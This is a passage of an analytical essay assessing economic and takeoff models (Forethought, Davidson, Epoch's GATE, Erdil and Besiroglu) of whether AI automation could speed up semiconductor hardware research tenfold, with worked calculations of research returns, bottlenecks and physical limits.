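Progress has also become harder. The chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep transistor counts growing at the same rate. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write that improvements in density, power use and cost "have slowed to a crawl" despite massive research.

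The roadmaps have slipped too. In 2022 imec's chief executive, Luc Van den hove, said he was convinced that Moore's law would not stop (Passive Components Blog, *IMEC Charts Semiconductors Roadmap Path Beyond 1nm*, 2022). At the time, imec expected the A2 node in 2036 (Bits&Chips). The 2025 edition of its roadmap moved the node to 2039 (PC Gamer, *New chip industry roadmap*), and the 2026 edition moved it to about 2041. The node is now about 15 years away, compared with 14 in 2022. Stacked transistors slipped from 2031 (SemiWiki discussion of the 2025 edition) to 2033.

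The two accounts are compatible, because the industry found replacements for failing methods by putting more effort into the search. The estimated energy limit for CMOS applies to one way of building chips, and people have often got around limits of that kind. Landauer's limit follows from thermodynamics, so a better transistor can't get around it, and only a computer that avoids erasing information could.

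Past replacements such as FinFETs and EUV lithography spent decades in laboratories before chipmakers needed them. Always Be Curious describes the industry's research pipeline as full of ideas for the next 20 years. If research moved ten times faster, those ideas would last two years.

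## What do models of an intelligence explosion assume about chip research?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would be better at designing machines. It could design an even better one, and so on, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". Forethought describes three feedback loops that could drive one.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay |
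|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other software for AI | About three months to train a new leading model |
| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to fit new technology into fabs, then many months to print chips |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots, from mining onwards | Years to build new fabs |

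In the chip technology loop, AI takes over all the thinking that chip engineers do now and develops better chips. Existing fabs make these chips, AI developers use them to train and run more capable AI, and that AI does more and better chip research. Forethought counts only the thinking as part of this loop. It treats wafer runs and other experiments as delays and as a deduction from the returns to research.

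### Delays, and why software would come first

The delays vary within the loop. Forethought notes that a fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, whereas ASML has to build a better EUV machine and a fab has to install it before the machine can print anything. "Months" is a fair estimate for a new recipe on installed machines, but other recent improvements took longer. Rubin took about a year from tape-out to first sale, and High-NA machines took two and a half years from first shipment to first product.

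Forethought expects AI to take over software research before chip research, for several reasons. AI developers have trouble getting data to train on, because chip researchers don't work at AI companies and often pass on specialised knowledge from master to apprentice. Chip research also involves more varied tasks, and an AI system can't easily check its own work when the test is a physical experiment.

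These reasons apply more to fabrication than to chip design, where an agent can test its own logic code in simulation. So AI could take over much of chip design soon after software, and process research a good deal later.

Software would also improve more often, even if AI took over software and hardware research on the same day. An AI developer could train about four models, one after another, in the year that Rubin took to go from tape-out to first sale.

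Forethought sketches three scenarios it finds fairly plausible, and chip research starts out fast in only one of them. In that scenario, AI software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chip research and production. In another, software progress slows after a thousand-fold gain, and the feedback loops in chip research and production start slowly. In the third, better software and chip technology are not enough to accelerate progress, so AI has to automate chip production as well. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only later.

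### How Forethought gets an r of 4

Once AI does all the research, better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the chips further. The parameter r is the number of times chip quality doubles when research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. Forethought estimates r for the chip technology loop in four steps.

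| Step | Reasoning | r |
|---|---|---|
| Start from history | Doubling all research inputs has brought about five doublings of price-performance | 5 |
| Count only thinking | AI supplies the thinking, assumed to be 60% of inputs | 3 |
| Add the gain in capability | Better chips allow more copies of an AI system, and also more capable ones | About 6 |
| Allow for diminishing returns | Researchers find the easiest improvements first | About 4 |

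Forethought lowers its estimate of r further, by an unspecified amount, because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits. It concludes that r is still "comfortably above 1", and puts the probability that this loop alone would make progress accelerate at "very roughly" 65%, assuming no regulation or other human obstacles. The equivalent figures are 50% for the software loop and 80% for chip production.

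The starting value comes from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Davidson, who also co-wrote Forethought's analysis, divided the growth of price-performance by the growth of cumulative research spending for each of several periods.

| Period | r |
|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 |

Davidson chose the GPU figure. It shows that r is similar when progress is measured by price-performance instead of transistor counts. But it doesn't independently confirm the r of 5 from Moore's law, because he took his spending data from Bloom and colleagues.

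The doubling from 3 to 6 also relies on Davidson's work. If chips become twice as good, a company can run twice as many copies of its AI and also train a larger model. Davidson estimated that doubling the size of a training run multiplies what the AI achieves per unit of computing by two to four. Forethought uses the lower figure, but offers no evidence that the gain would be as large in chip research. Without this doubling, the final r would be about 2.

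The reduction from 6 to 4 is a judgement, though a reasonable one. It lowers r by a third, and Davidson's estimates fell by about 40% between his first two periods. However, r would keep falling as chips approached their physical limits.

Forethought gives chips a probability of only 65%, even though their r of 4 is far above the threshold of 1. It gives software 50% with an r of about 1.2. Forethought doesn't explain how it turned either value into a probability, but it must have serious doubts about the inputs for chips. One worry it states is that extra intelligence may not help much if research is already close to limits that thinking can't remove.

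### Does multiplying by 60% account for physical work?

The research equation from earlier shows what the second step assumes. Suppose that spending on chips and the number of experiments stay fixed. If chips become H times as good, there are H times as many AI researchers and each does H times as much, so the amount of thinking grows by H². With a Cobb-Douglas function and a 60% share for thinking, research effort is:

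E = (H²)^0.6 = H^1.2

Putting this into the research equation gives:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(1.2λ − β)

Growth accelerates if 1.2λ is greater than β. Since r = λ/β, this means 1.2r must be greater than 1. With r = 5, 1.2r is 6, which is Forethought's figure before the last reduction.

So multiplying r by 60% is correct if thinking can replace experiments as easily as in the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1. If σ is lower, experiments increasingly limit research as thinking grows, and the right multiplier falls below 60%. The table starts from Forethought's final r of 4 and shows how it would change with today's number of experiments.

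| Thinking, relative to today | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 times | 4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 times | 4 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 times | 4 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

At σ = 0.5, r drops below 1 once there is about 8.5 times as much thinking as today, by which point research effort has only about doubled. At σ = 0.8, progress can still accelerate with 1,000 times as much thinking. The 60% multiplier therefore accounts for the physical bottleneck at the start of the loop but not for how the bottleneck worsens as thinking increases.

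The share assigned to thinking may also be too high for fabrication. By the lower estimates, TSMC spends 17% to 34% of its research budget on people. If thinking's share is 34%, Forethought's method gives an r of 2.3 instead of 4, and if it is 17%, an r of 1.1. Both results assume σ = 1. With any lower σ, the 17% case would soon fall below the threshold.

Nor can any percentage represent the time that engineers spend waiting for wafer runs.

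### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson developed his estimate of r for a larger model, which he published in 2023 while at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. He used the model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Epoch coded the model and ran the simulations. The model has been influential, and one review posted with *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* calls it "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

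The approach is "compute-centric" because it assumes that training AI with more effective compute makes it more capable. More spending, better price-performance and better software all raise the effective compute in the largest training run. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* represents production with three equations, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each equation combines equipment, human labour and AI. In each time step of a simulation, better chips allow a larger training run, the new AI can do more research tasks, and the extra research produces still better chips.

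These are Davidson's main assumptions about hardware research:

| Feature | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | r = 5.2, falling towards zero near physical limits | GPU price-performance, 2006–2022 |
| Work that needs physical equipment | 30% of research tasks | Spending on research in general, not on chips |
| Most that unlimited AI could achieve with today's equipment | About 100 times today's research | A "wild guess" |
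| Growth of human labour and equipment in hardware research | About 17% a year, up from about 4% | Cases such as American military research after 1950 and recent spending by ASML and Nvidia |
| Delay between designing a chip and starting to make it | Optional | Fabs may need new equipment |

The faster growth in labour and equipment begins when governments and investors recognise how much AI could be worth. It would not bring a tenfold speed-up by itself. If cumulative research spending grew by 17% a year, price-performance would double about every nine months, which is less than three times the recent pace. Reaching that pace would take more than ten years, because the cumulative total includes decades of past spending and so its growth rate rises slowly.

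AI also speeds up hardware research as it takes over more tasks, because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks and companies can run more copies of the AI on the automated ones. Davidson estimated that once AI could do about a quarter of the cognitive tasks, or somewhat more if bottlenecks were severe, it would contribute more to the growth of hardware research than rising human investment would.

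### What speed-up does the model produce?

In Davidson's simulations, hardware progress becomes about ten times as fast between ten years and one year before full automation, and nearly all of the speed-up comes near the end of that period.

| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of price-performance | Speed relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 1 |
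| 5 | 2.7 years | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.6 times |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 10 times |

A doubling time of 0.3 years, or about 110 days, is about a seventh of the more recent doubling time of 2.2 years. This is remarkable because people are still doing some of the research at that point.

The result depends heavily on the guess that unlimited AI could multiply research by 100. If 30% of the work is physical, a ceiling of 100 implies a σ of about 0.8. With the same σ but a physical share of 40%, the ceiling falls to 39. The lower estimates for TSMC lead to physical shares of 66%, which gives a ceiling of about 5, and 83%, which gives about 2. Davidson's 30% comes from data in which labour makes up 65% to 90% of research costs, and it counts everything researchers do as thinking, including hands-on work.

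The parallelization penalty lowers the gain further. If λ is 0.5, making progress ten times as fast takes 100 times the research effort, which is barely within Davidson's ceiling. He found the penalty to be the third most important parameter for how quickly AI would take over all cognitive tasks.

The model also leaves out learning cycles. It represents physical experiments as an amount of equipment, so a fab with twice as many machines gets more research done, and no experiment has a minimum length. With 60-day priority runs, a process team could not complete two full runs in sequence during each 110-day doubling. The optional delay doesn't solve this, because it comes after the design is finished. It postpones the better chips but doesn't make researchers wait for results before they continue.

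Davidson accounts for the time it takes to replace old chips, since AI systems run on all the chips in data centres, not only the newest. For a rough estimate of the world's computing power, he assumed that the stock of chips was twice a year's production. On that assumption, adding a year's output of chips that are twice as good would double total computing power, while adding chips of the old quality would raise it by half. Doubling the quality of new chips therefore gives only a third more computing power after a year than leaving their quality unchanged. Davidson expected this effect to slow any runaway improvement in hardware at first.

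He also left out the delay before companies put new AI to use, which he expected to be short in chip research and production because customers aren't directly involved. That is a good argument for expecting little delay from regulation and public distrust, but fabs also have technical reasons to be cautious, since one bad change can ruin months of wafer production.

Davidson's spending data covered all semiconductor research, about $80 billion in 2022. He thought the model might therefore underestimate hardware progress in the short term, because designing better AI chips on existing processes depends on a much smaller field, which could grow faster. He thought it might also overestimate progress in the long term, because new kinds of computing depend on a larger field that includes materials science.

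### Forecasts that don't need faster chip research

Some well-known forecasts leave out the chip technology loop. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI that makes AI research many times faster, but the speed-up applies to algorithms, not to computing power. A supplement forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow by 35% a year from better chips and by another 65% from higher production. The 35% is close to the recent pace, so hardware research doesn't speed up noticeably before the forecast ends in December 2027. The project's later forecasting model, released in December 2025, doesn't include automated hardware research either.

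Leaving out chip research is sensible over such a short period, because a new chip idea takes at least two years to reach a data centre. Davidson also thought it more likely than not that software would improve faster and faster for a while on a nearly fixed stock of chips.

Forecasts of this kind could be right even if chip research never got much faster, so we can learn little from evidence for them about a tenfold speed-up in hardware research. Chip research matters more if software progress slows early, because further acceleration would then have to come from better chips or more of them.

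### Accelerating progress and tenfold progress

Forethought separately considers how fast progress would be just after AI takes over, whether it would then accelerate, and how fast it would eventually become. Its 65% estimate applies only to whether progress accelerates. It suggests that AI progress as a whole could conceivably end up 100 times as fast as it has been recently, arguing in part that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. Forethought says it is hard to know whether chip technology could ever progress that fast.

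A tenfold speed-up doesn't require acceleration, but without it the speed-up may be brief. Suppose AI made chip research ten times as fast as soon as it took over, but r, after Forethought's adjustments, was only 0.8. With λ = 1, the pace would fall to about four times today's after a 23-fold gain in price-performance.

Progress can also accelerate for years without becoming ten times as fast. Suppose AI takes over chip research, progress at first stays at its recent pace of 37% a year, and r is 4, as Forethought estimates. Reducing r from 6 to 4 is equivalent to setting β at 0.3λ in the research equation, so the growth rate rises in proportion to H^(0.9λ).

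| λ | Gain in price-performance before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13-fold | 3.2 years |
| 0.75 | 30-fold | 4.2 years |
| 0.5 | 170-fold | 6.4 years |
| 0.4 | 600-fold | 7.9 years |

Progress accelerates in every row, but takes three to eight years to reach a tenfold pace. An initial jump, better AI software or more chip factories would shorten these times. Delays in fabs, slow replacement of old chips or a σ below 1 would lengthen them.

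With λ at 0.5 or lower, chips would also have to improve more than 100-fold before progress reached the tenfold pace. The central estimate is that ordinary CMOS chips can become only about 54 times more energy-efficient. Unless price-performance improved much faster than efficiency, they would probably reach that limit first.

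## What do economic growth models assume about hardware research?

Economic growth models include a wider loop in which better chips make the rest of the economy more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more chip research. Two recent models have an explicit equation for hardware research, but they give nearly opposite impressions of how easily that research could speed up. In the model that Davidson and colleagues published in 2026, growth becomes explosive once AI does just over a fifth of hardware research. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a tenfold speed-up would need a yearly research budget about 12,600 times the size of the world economy.

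### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues divide the economy into four sectors: software research, hardware research, general research and the production of goods and services. AI does a certain share of the tasks in each sector, and people do the rest. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if:

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

Here fS is the share of tasks that AI does in software research, fH the share in hardware research, fA the share in general research and fY the share in production.

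The condition adds up the effects of 1% more AI labour. If AI does a share f of a sector's tasks, research effort or output in that sector rises by f%. Software research has returns (r) of 1, so software improves by fS%. Hardware research has an r of 5, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues from Moore's law, so price-performance improves by 5fH%. Output rises by fY% directly, and by a further 0.53fA% because general research makes the whole economy more productive. (The 0.53 matches an r of 0.32 divided by a labour share of 60%, the part of national income that goes to workers.)

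Better software and better chips let the same budget run more AI labour, and higher output makes the budget bigger. If a 1% increase in AI labour produces gains that add up to more than 1%, each increase leads to a larger one.

| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Hardware and software research equally | 17% |
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
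| All sectors except hardware research | 40% |
| Software research only | Even 100% falls just short |

The first three results come from the paper, and the last two follow from the condition. Hardware research makes the biggest difference because its r is high. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in final production. The condition gives a factor of five for that comparison. Comparing hardware research with general research instead gives a factor of about 9 (5 ÷ 0.53), which is closer to the column's figure.

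The effects of automation rise steeply just below the 13% threshold. According to the column, AI would have to do 8% of tasks in every sector to double long-run growth. By the same equations, about 12% would eventually raise growth tenfold, provided the human workforce grows equally quickly in every sector. So a lasting tenfold speed-up of hardware research doesn't require an explosion. But the result is very sensitive to r. If r for hardware were 4 instead of 5, the same 12% would make growth only about four times as fast.

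### Six years to a singularity

In growth economics, a singularity is a point at which output would become infinite. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors. The terms of the condition then add up to 1.33, and the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Hardware research contributes 0.25 to that total, which is about three-quarters of the amount above 1.

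Hardware progress starts at 37% a year and must pass ten times that rate before the singularity. On the simplest curve that ends in a singularity, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. If hardware followed that curve from the start, it would reach the tenfold rate after about 5.4 years, when a tenth of the six years remained.

The amount of AI labour this requires is enormous. With AI doing 5% of hardware research, effort is proportional to AI labour to the power of 0.05, assuming that the number of people stays the same. Ten times the effort therefore takes:

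10^(1/0.05) = 10²⁰ times as much AI labour

This assumes no parallelization penalty (λ = 1). The simulation can supply so much labour because it sets no limit on software progress, so the hardware speed-up results mostly from that progress.

### What the threshold says about speed

Passing the threshold only means that progress will accelerate. Davidson and colleagues warn in their column that an economy just past it may need many decades to reach a singularity.

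The delay is easy to calculate for hardware alone. Suppose AI does part of hardware research and no work in the other sectors, the human workforce and spending on chips stay constant, and λ is 1. Suppose also that chips that are twice as good run twice as many AI workers, and that progress starts at 37% a year.

| Share of hardware research that AI does | Gain in price-performance before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
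|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never reached | Never |
| 30% | 10 billion-fold | 29 years |
| 50% | 2,200-fold | 9.5 years |
| 100% | 18-fold | 3.6 years |

At exactly 20%, AI labour grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. Price-performance would keep growing at 37% a year without more people, but growth wouldn't accelerate. At 30%, growth would accelerate so slowly that chips would hit physical limits long before the pace rose tenfold.

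A lower λ slows progress but doesn't move the threshold, because the condition depends only on r. With λ at 0.5, the last row becomes a 316-fold gain over seven years. The condition is therefore useful for judging whether a feedback loop can sustain itself, but it is little help in predicting whether hardware research will be ten times as fast in any particular year.

### Research without wafers

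The basic version of the model treats labour, from people or AI, as the only input to research and leaves out physical inputs such as wafers, machines and time in the fab. But the r of 5 comes from spending on both labour and physical inputs, while the condition applies it to labour alone.

If the number of experiments stays fixed, 5fH has to shrink in proportion to thinking's share of hardware research. The table uses the 60% that Forethought assumes and the two lower estimates for TSMC. It also assumes that thinking can replace experiments fairly easily (σ = 1).

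| Thinking's share of hardware research | Number in front of fH | Threshold for hardware research alone | Threshold for all sectors equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the model | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 60% | 3 | 33% | 18% |
| 34% | 1.7 | 59% | 24% |
| 17% | 0.85 | Out of reach | 30% |

Even in the last row, only 30% automation across the economy is needed for an explosion. The general conclusion is therefore fairly robust, but the finding that hardware research is especially important is not.

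Physical inputs can also help the loop, because chip companies in a richer economy have more money to spend on wafers and machines. If experiments grew as fast as output and made up 40% of hardware research, the threshold for all sectors would fall slightly, from 13% to 12%. So it matters a great deal whether companies can buy the missing input. They can buy more wafers and machines, but spending more barely shortens a wafer run.

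A singularity also requires the loop to keep its strength however good the chips become, although r should fall as they approach physical limits.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge much of this. In their column, they call the result "a statement about possibility" and list three things that will affect whether and how fast an explosion happens: tasks that remain hard to automate, physical constraints on building computing power, and the pace at which AI takes over new tasks.

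### How GATE represents hardware research

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) simulates the world economy year by year. Investment in AI pays for chips and research, the resulting computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. An imaginary planner, who wants people to consume as much as possible over the long run, divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital.

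Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations that a dollar of hardware can perform in a year. Its equation has the same form as the research equation used earlier, but the input is money instead of effort:

growth rate of H = θ × I^λ × H^(−φ)

I is yearly spending on hardware research, and φ plays the part of β. These are the default values:

| Quantity | Default | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
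| Starting growth of H | 27.5% a year | Recent trend |
| Starting spending | $100 billion a year | Budgets of large chip companies, extended to about 100 firms |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.4 for research labour, times 0.35 for turning money into labour |
| φ | 0.0769 | 0.4 divided by 5.2, Davidson's earlier estimate of r |
| Most that H can improve | 100,000-fold | Energy limit of ordinary chips and cheaper electricity |

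The spending figure is rough. Epoch AI started with Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion and assumed that the second-largest company's budget was half that size, the third-largest's was a third, and so on. The sum is about $90 billion, which Epoch rounded up. Davidson's earlier figure for the same year is close, at $80 billion.

### Fourteen million times the spending

By the same calculation as for research effort, making growth ten times as fast at once takes:

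10^(1/0.14) ≈ 14 million times the spending

Starting from $100 billion a year, spending on hardware research would have to rise to $1.4 million trillion a year to make chips improve ten times as fast. GATE puts the world's yearly output at $110 trillion. If the world spent all of it on hardware research, chips would improve only 2.7 times as fast.

After a 23-fold gain in price-performance, spending would have to rise another 54-fold to hold the same pace, partly because research gets harder and partly because of the cap on H.

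The 14 million figure is not reliable as a forecast, because it depends almost entirely on the product of two uncertain numbers. The first is a λ of 0.4, which Epoch took from the chess engine Stockfish. On its own, it implies that a tenfold speedup needs 316 times as much research labour. The second, 0.35, means that doubling a research budget buys only 27% more research labour, so 316 times the labour requires about 14 million times the budget.

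A low value makes some sense while companies compete for a limited number of human experts, since more money then mostly raises salaries. It makes much less sense once AI does the research, because doubling spending buys about twice as many AI workers. Without the 0.35, the budget would be $32 trillion a year, or 29% of world output, which is still implausibly high but would drop quickly as AI labour became cheaper.

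Epoch says users can lower λ to get more conservative results, in line with traditional views of human bottlenecks in research. The sandbox accepts values from 0.0625 to 1. A tenfold speed-up takes ten times the spending when λ is 1 and ten quadrillion times when λ is 0.0625.

GATE's default values are also inconsistent. Epoch multiplied λ by 0.35 but calculated φ from the original λ of 0.4, so r, which is λ divided by φ, is 1.8 instead of 5.2. Yet Davidson obtained the 5.2 from spending data, so it already reflects much of what is lost in turning money into research. With an r of 1.8, spending has to rise 15% a year just to keep chips improving at 27.5% a year, even without the cap. That is more than twice the 6.8% yearly rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured, although they adjusted for wages and GATE does not. GATE's defaults therefore look too pessimistic even about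 ordinary progress.

### A cap on efficiency and a cost for growing fast

Growth in H slows as H nears its cap. The default range covers five orders of magnitude, and each tenfold improvement lowers the growth rate by a fifth of its original value, in addition to the slowdown from φ. After a 23-fold gain, the cap alone has reduced growth by 27%.

The maximum comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate of how efficient ordinary CMOS chips could become. Epoch assumed that electricity becomes ten times cheaper and that a chip lasts ten years, then worked out how many operations a dollar of electricity could pay for. However, the maximum is for 4-bit numbers, while the starting value uses the H100's 16-bit speed. Using 16 bits for both would leave room for a 10,000-fold improvement instead of 100,000-fold. The sandbox lets users move the maximum by two orders of magnitude in either direction, so this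 error is well within the stated uncertainty.

GATE also makes it expensive to add computing power quickly. With x as the yearly addition divided by the existing stock of computing power, the average cost rises by a factor of:

((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

Adding a quarter of the existing stock in a year costs about twice as much per unit as adding a tiny amount, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much. Epoch set the time scale at two years, citing data on 635 chip factories that took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. The fourth power reflects a judgement that chip supply is harder to expand than other kinds of capital.

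In GATE, this cost depends on the amount of computing power added, not the number of chips. Suppose a company's budget adds a quarter of the existing stock each year, and chips then become 23 times better. The same budget would add only about 4.2 times as much computing power as before. But a fab that switches to a better design on the same process can print about as many wafers as before. GATE thus treats better chips as if they needed more factories, which confuses the pace of research with the number of chips.

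In GATE, though, money spent on research raises H immediately, and new chips have the higher efficiency from then on. Chips already in data centres don't improve, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

### Why the two models differ so much

Davidson and colleagues ask whether automated research can sustain its own acceleration, and λ does not affect their answer. The 14 million figure depends almost entirely on λ because it comes from asking how much money it would take to speed up hardware research immediately.

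The models also give AI different roles. Davidson and colleagues have AI do research tasks in the hardware sector, so every improvement in software or chips adds to research effort. In GATE, AI takes over tasks in production, and the extra output can pay for more hardware research. The equation for H contains only spending, and software progress doesn't increase how much research each dollar buys. Epoch also leaves out any effect of AI on general research, and warns that this may make its estimates too conservative.

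The other large difference is in how far software and hardware can improve. GATE's defaults cap improvement at 10,000-fold for software and 100,000-fold for hardware, so a given amount spent on chips could eventually supply up to a billion times as much AI labour. In the singularity simulation, making hardware research ten times as fast takes 10²⁰ times as much AI labour. With a billion times as much and 5% automation, research effort would rise only 2.8-fold. Each further thousandfold increase in spending on chips would raise research effort by 40%.

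Davidson and colleagues model AI's effect on chip research more realistically than GATE does, because their model has AI doing the research as well as funding it. GATE is more realistic about where that progress would have to stop. Neither model includes experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

### Weak links

Davidson and colleagues combine the tasks in each sector with a Cobb-Douglas function, so plenty of AI labour on a few tasks can make up for a shortage of people on the rest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue against this optimism in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They say weak links "tame the growth explosion", because when every task in a chain has to get done, the slowest ones hold back the total. Davidson and colleagues call this mechanism "endogenous dampening": each additional AI worker raises output by less, so growth from AI trails off.

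GATE includes weak links of this kind in production. Its default for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, based on estimates for whole economies. There is no comparable estimate for the tasks within chip research, but the same value shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose unlimited AI does a share f of hardware research and everyone it replaces moves to the remaining tasks. The most that research effort can rise is then:

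(1 − f)^(−2.54)

| Share of hardware research that AI does | Most that effort can rise |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in the simulation | 1.14 times |
| 20%, the threshold for hardware research alone | 1.8 times |
| 40% | 3.7 times |
| 60% | 10 times |
| 80% | 59 times |

With weak links, crossing the 20% automation threshold would less than double research effort. A tenfold rise in effort would take 60% automation, and if λ is below 1, the pace of progress would rise less than tenfold.

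Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are an important part of the economics of AI. When they add bottlenecks to their model, growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is mathematically sound, because the ceiling in the table rises without limit as f approaches 100%. But the requirement is demanding for hardware research. At a tenfold pace, effort has to grow by a factor of 1.9 each year, so the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by 22% every year. AI could take over simulation, coding and analysis early on, and the remaining tasks would increasingly be physical work in fabs and laboratories.

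### Explosive growth without better chips

Economic growth can speed up without faster chip research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments for and against explosive growth. They define it as world output rising more than 30% above its previous maximum within a year, about ten times the usual growth rate in rich countries today.

Their first argument is about increasing returns. If AI can replace workers, investment can increase every input to production. Doubling all the inputs then roughly doubles output, and better technology increases it further. In their model, growth accelerates as long as r plus the exponent on capital is above 1. They use an r of 0.32 for the American economy, so the exponent only has to exceed 0.68. Growth would accelerate even if doubling the inputs raised output by only about 60%.

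Their second argument needs no technological progress at all. Suppose the economy reinvests a share s of its output in AI workers and other capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of setting up one AI worker is no more than:

s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu use a common estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, an AI worker as efficient as the brain would cost about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries. The result still holds if there are delays of a few years between investment and new AI workers.

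A forecast of explosive economic growth can therefore be right even if price-performance never improves again. But better chips would make the required investment much easier to reach. A 23-fold gain in price-performance would cut the cost of an AI worker to about $650 and the necessary investment to around 2% of output.

The third argument is that rapid automation could cause a brief jump in output, even if growth slowed afterwards.

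Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, and people's preference for goods made by other people. They think none rules out explosive growth, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They complain that many objections lack numbers. That is fair for the economy as a whole, but objections based on the time needed for wafer runs and stress tests do include numbers. These delays limit hardware research more directly than they limit an economy that can buy more of today's chips.

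### Models in which chips are only an input

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI can accelerate its own progress. Its basic models have equations for algorithms, AI capabilities and economic output, but none for hardware research. Computing power is set outside the models, though in an extended version higher output can pay for more of it.

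Their method still helps explain the hardware threshold. They measure each link in a feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, and progress accelerates by itself if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1. For chips with r = 5 and λ = 1, the first loop has a strength of 0.8, because a 1% better chip makes the next absolute gain 0.8% larger. AI therefore has to add more than 0.2 to bring the total above 1. If better chips mean proportionally more AI workers, this gives the 20% threshold for hardware research alone.

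Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities can change. A feedback loop may be strong enough to accelerate for a while and then weaken as people, data or computing power for experiments become scarce, producing a growth spurt instead of an endless explosion. Chip research could easily follow that path if AI first automated design and fabs then limited further progress.

They also make a rough estimate for AI software. Progress would keep accelerating on its own if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the effect has been about 9% since coding agents became available and is rising. In a note from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Neither percentage can be used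 to predict how fast chips will improve.

### What each model includes

The table adds Davidson's takeoff model from 2023, which has the most detailed treatment of hardware research among them.

| Model | Does AI do hardware research? | Physical inputs to hardware research | Delays | Limits on hardware | Parallelization penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | None in the basic version | None | None | Doesn't affect the threshold |
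| *GATE* | No, it only helps pay for it | Included in spending, not separate | None in research; fast expansion of computing power costs more | 100,000-fold improvement by default | λ of 0.14, applied to money |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, digital-worker argument | No hardware research | None | Delays in investment, in one version | Hardware prices stay constant | Not relevant |
| Cunningham and colleagues, basic models | No hardware research | None | None | Computing power comes from outside | Applies to software research |
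| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | Yes | 30% of research tasks need equipment | Optional delay after design | Returns fall towards zero | Yes |
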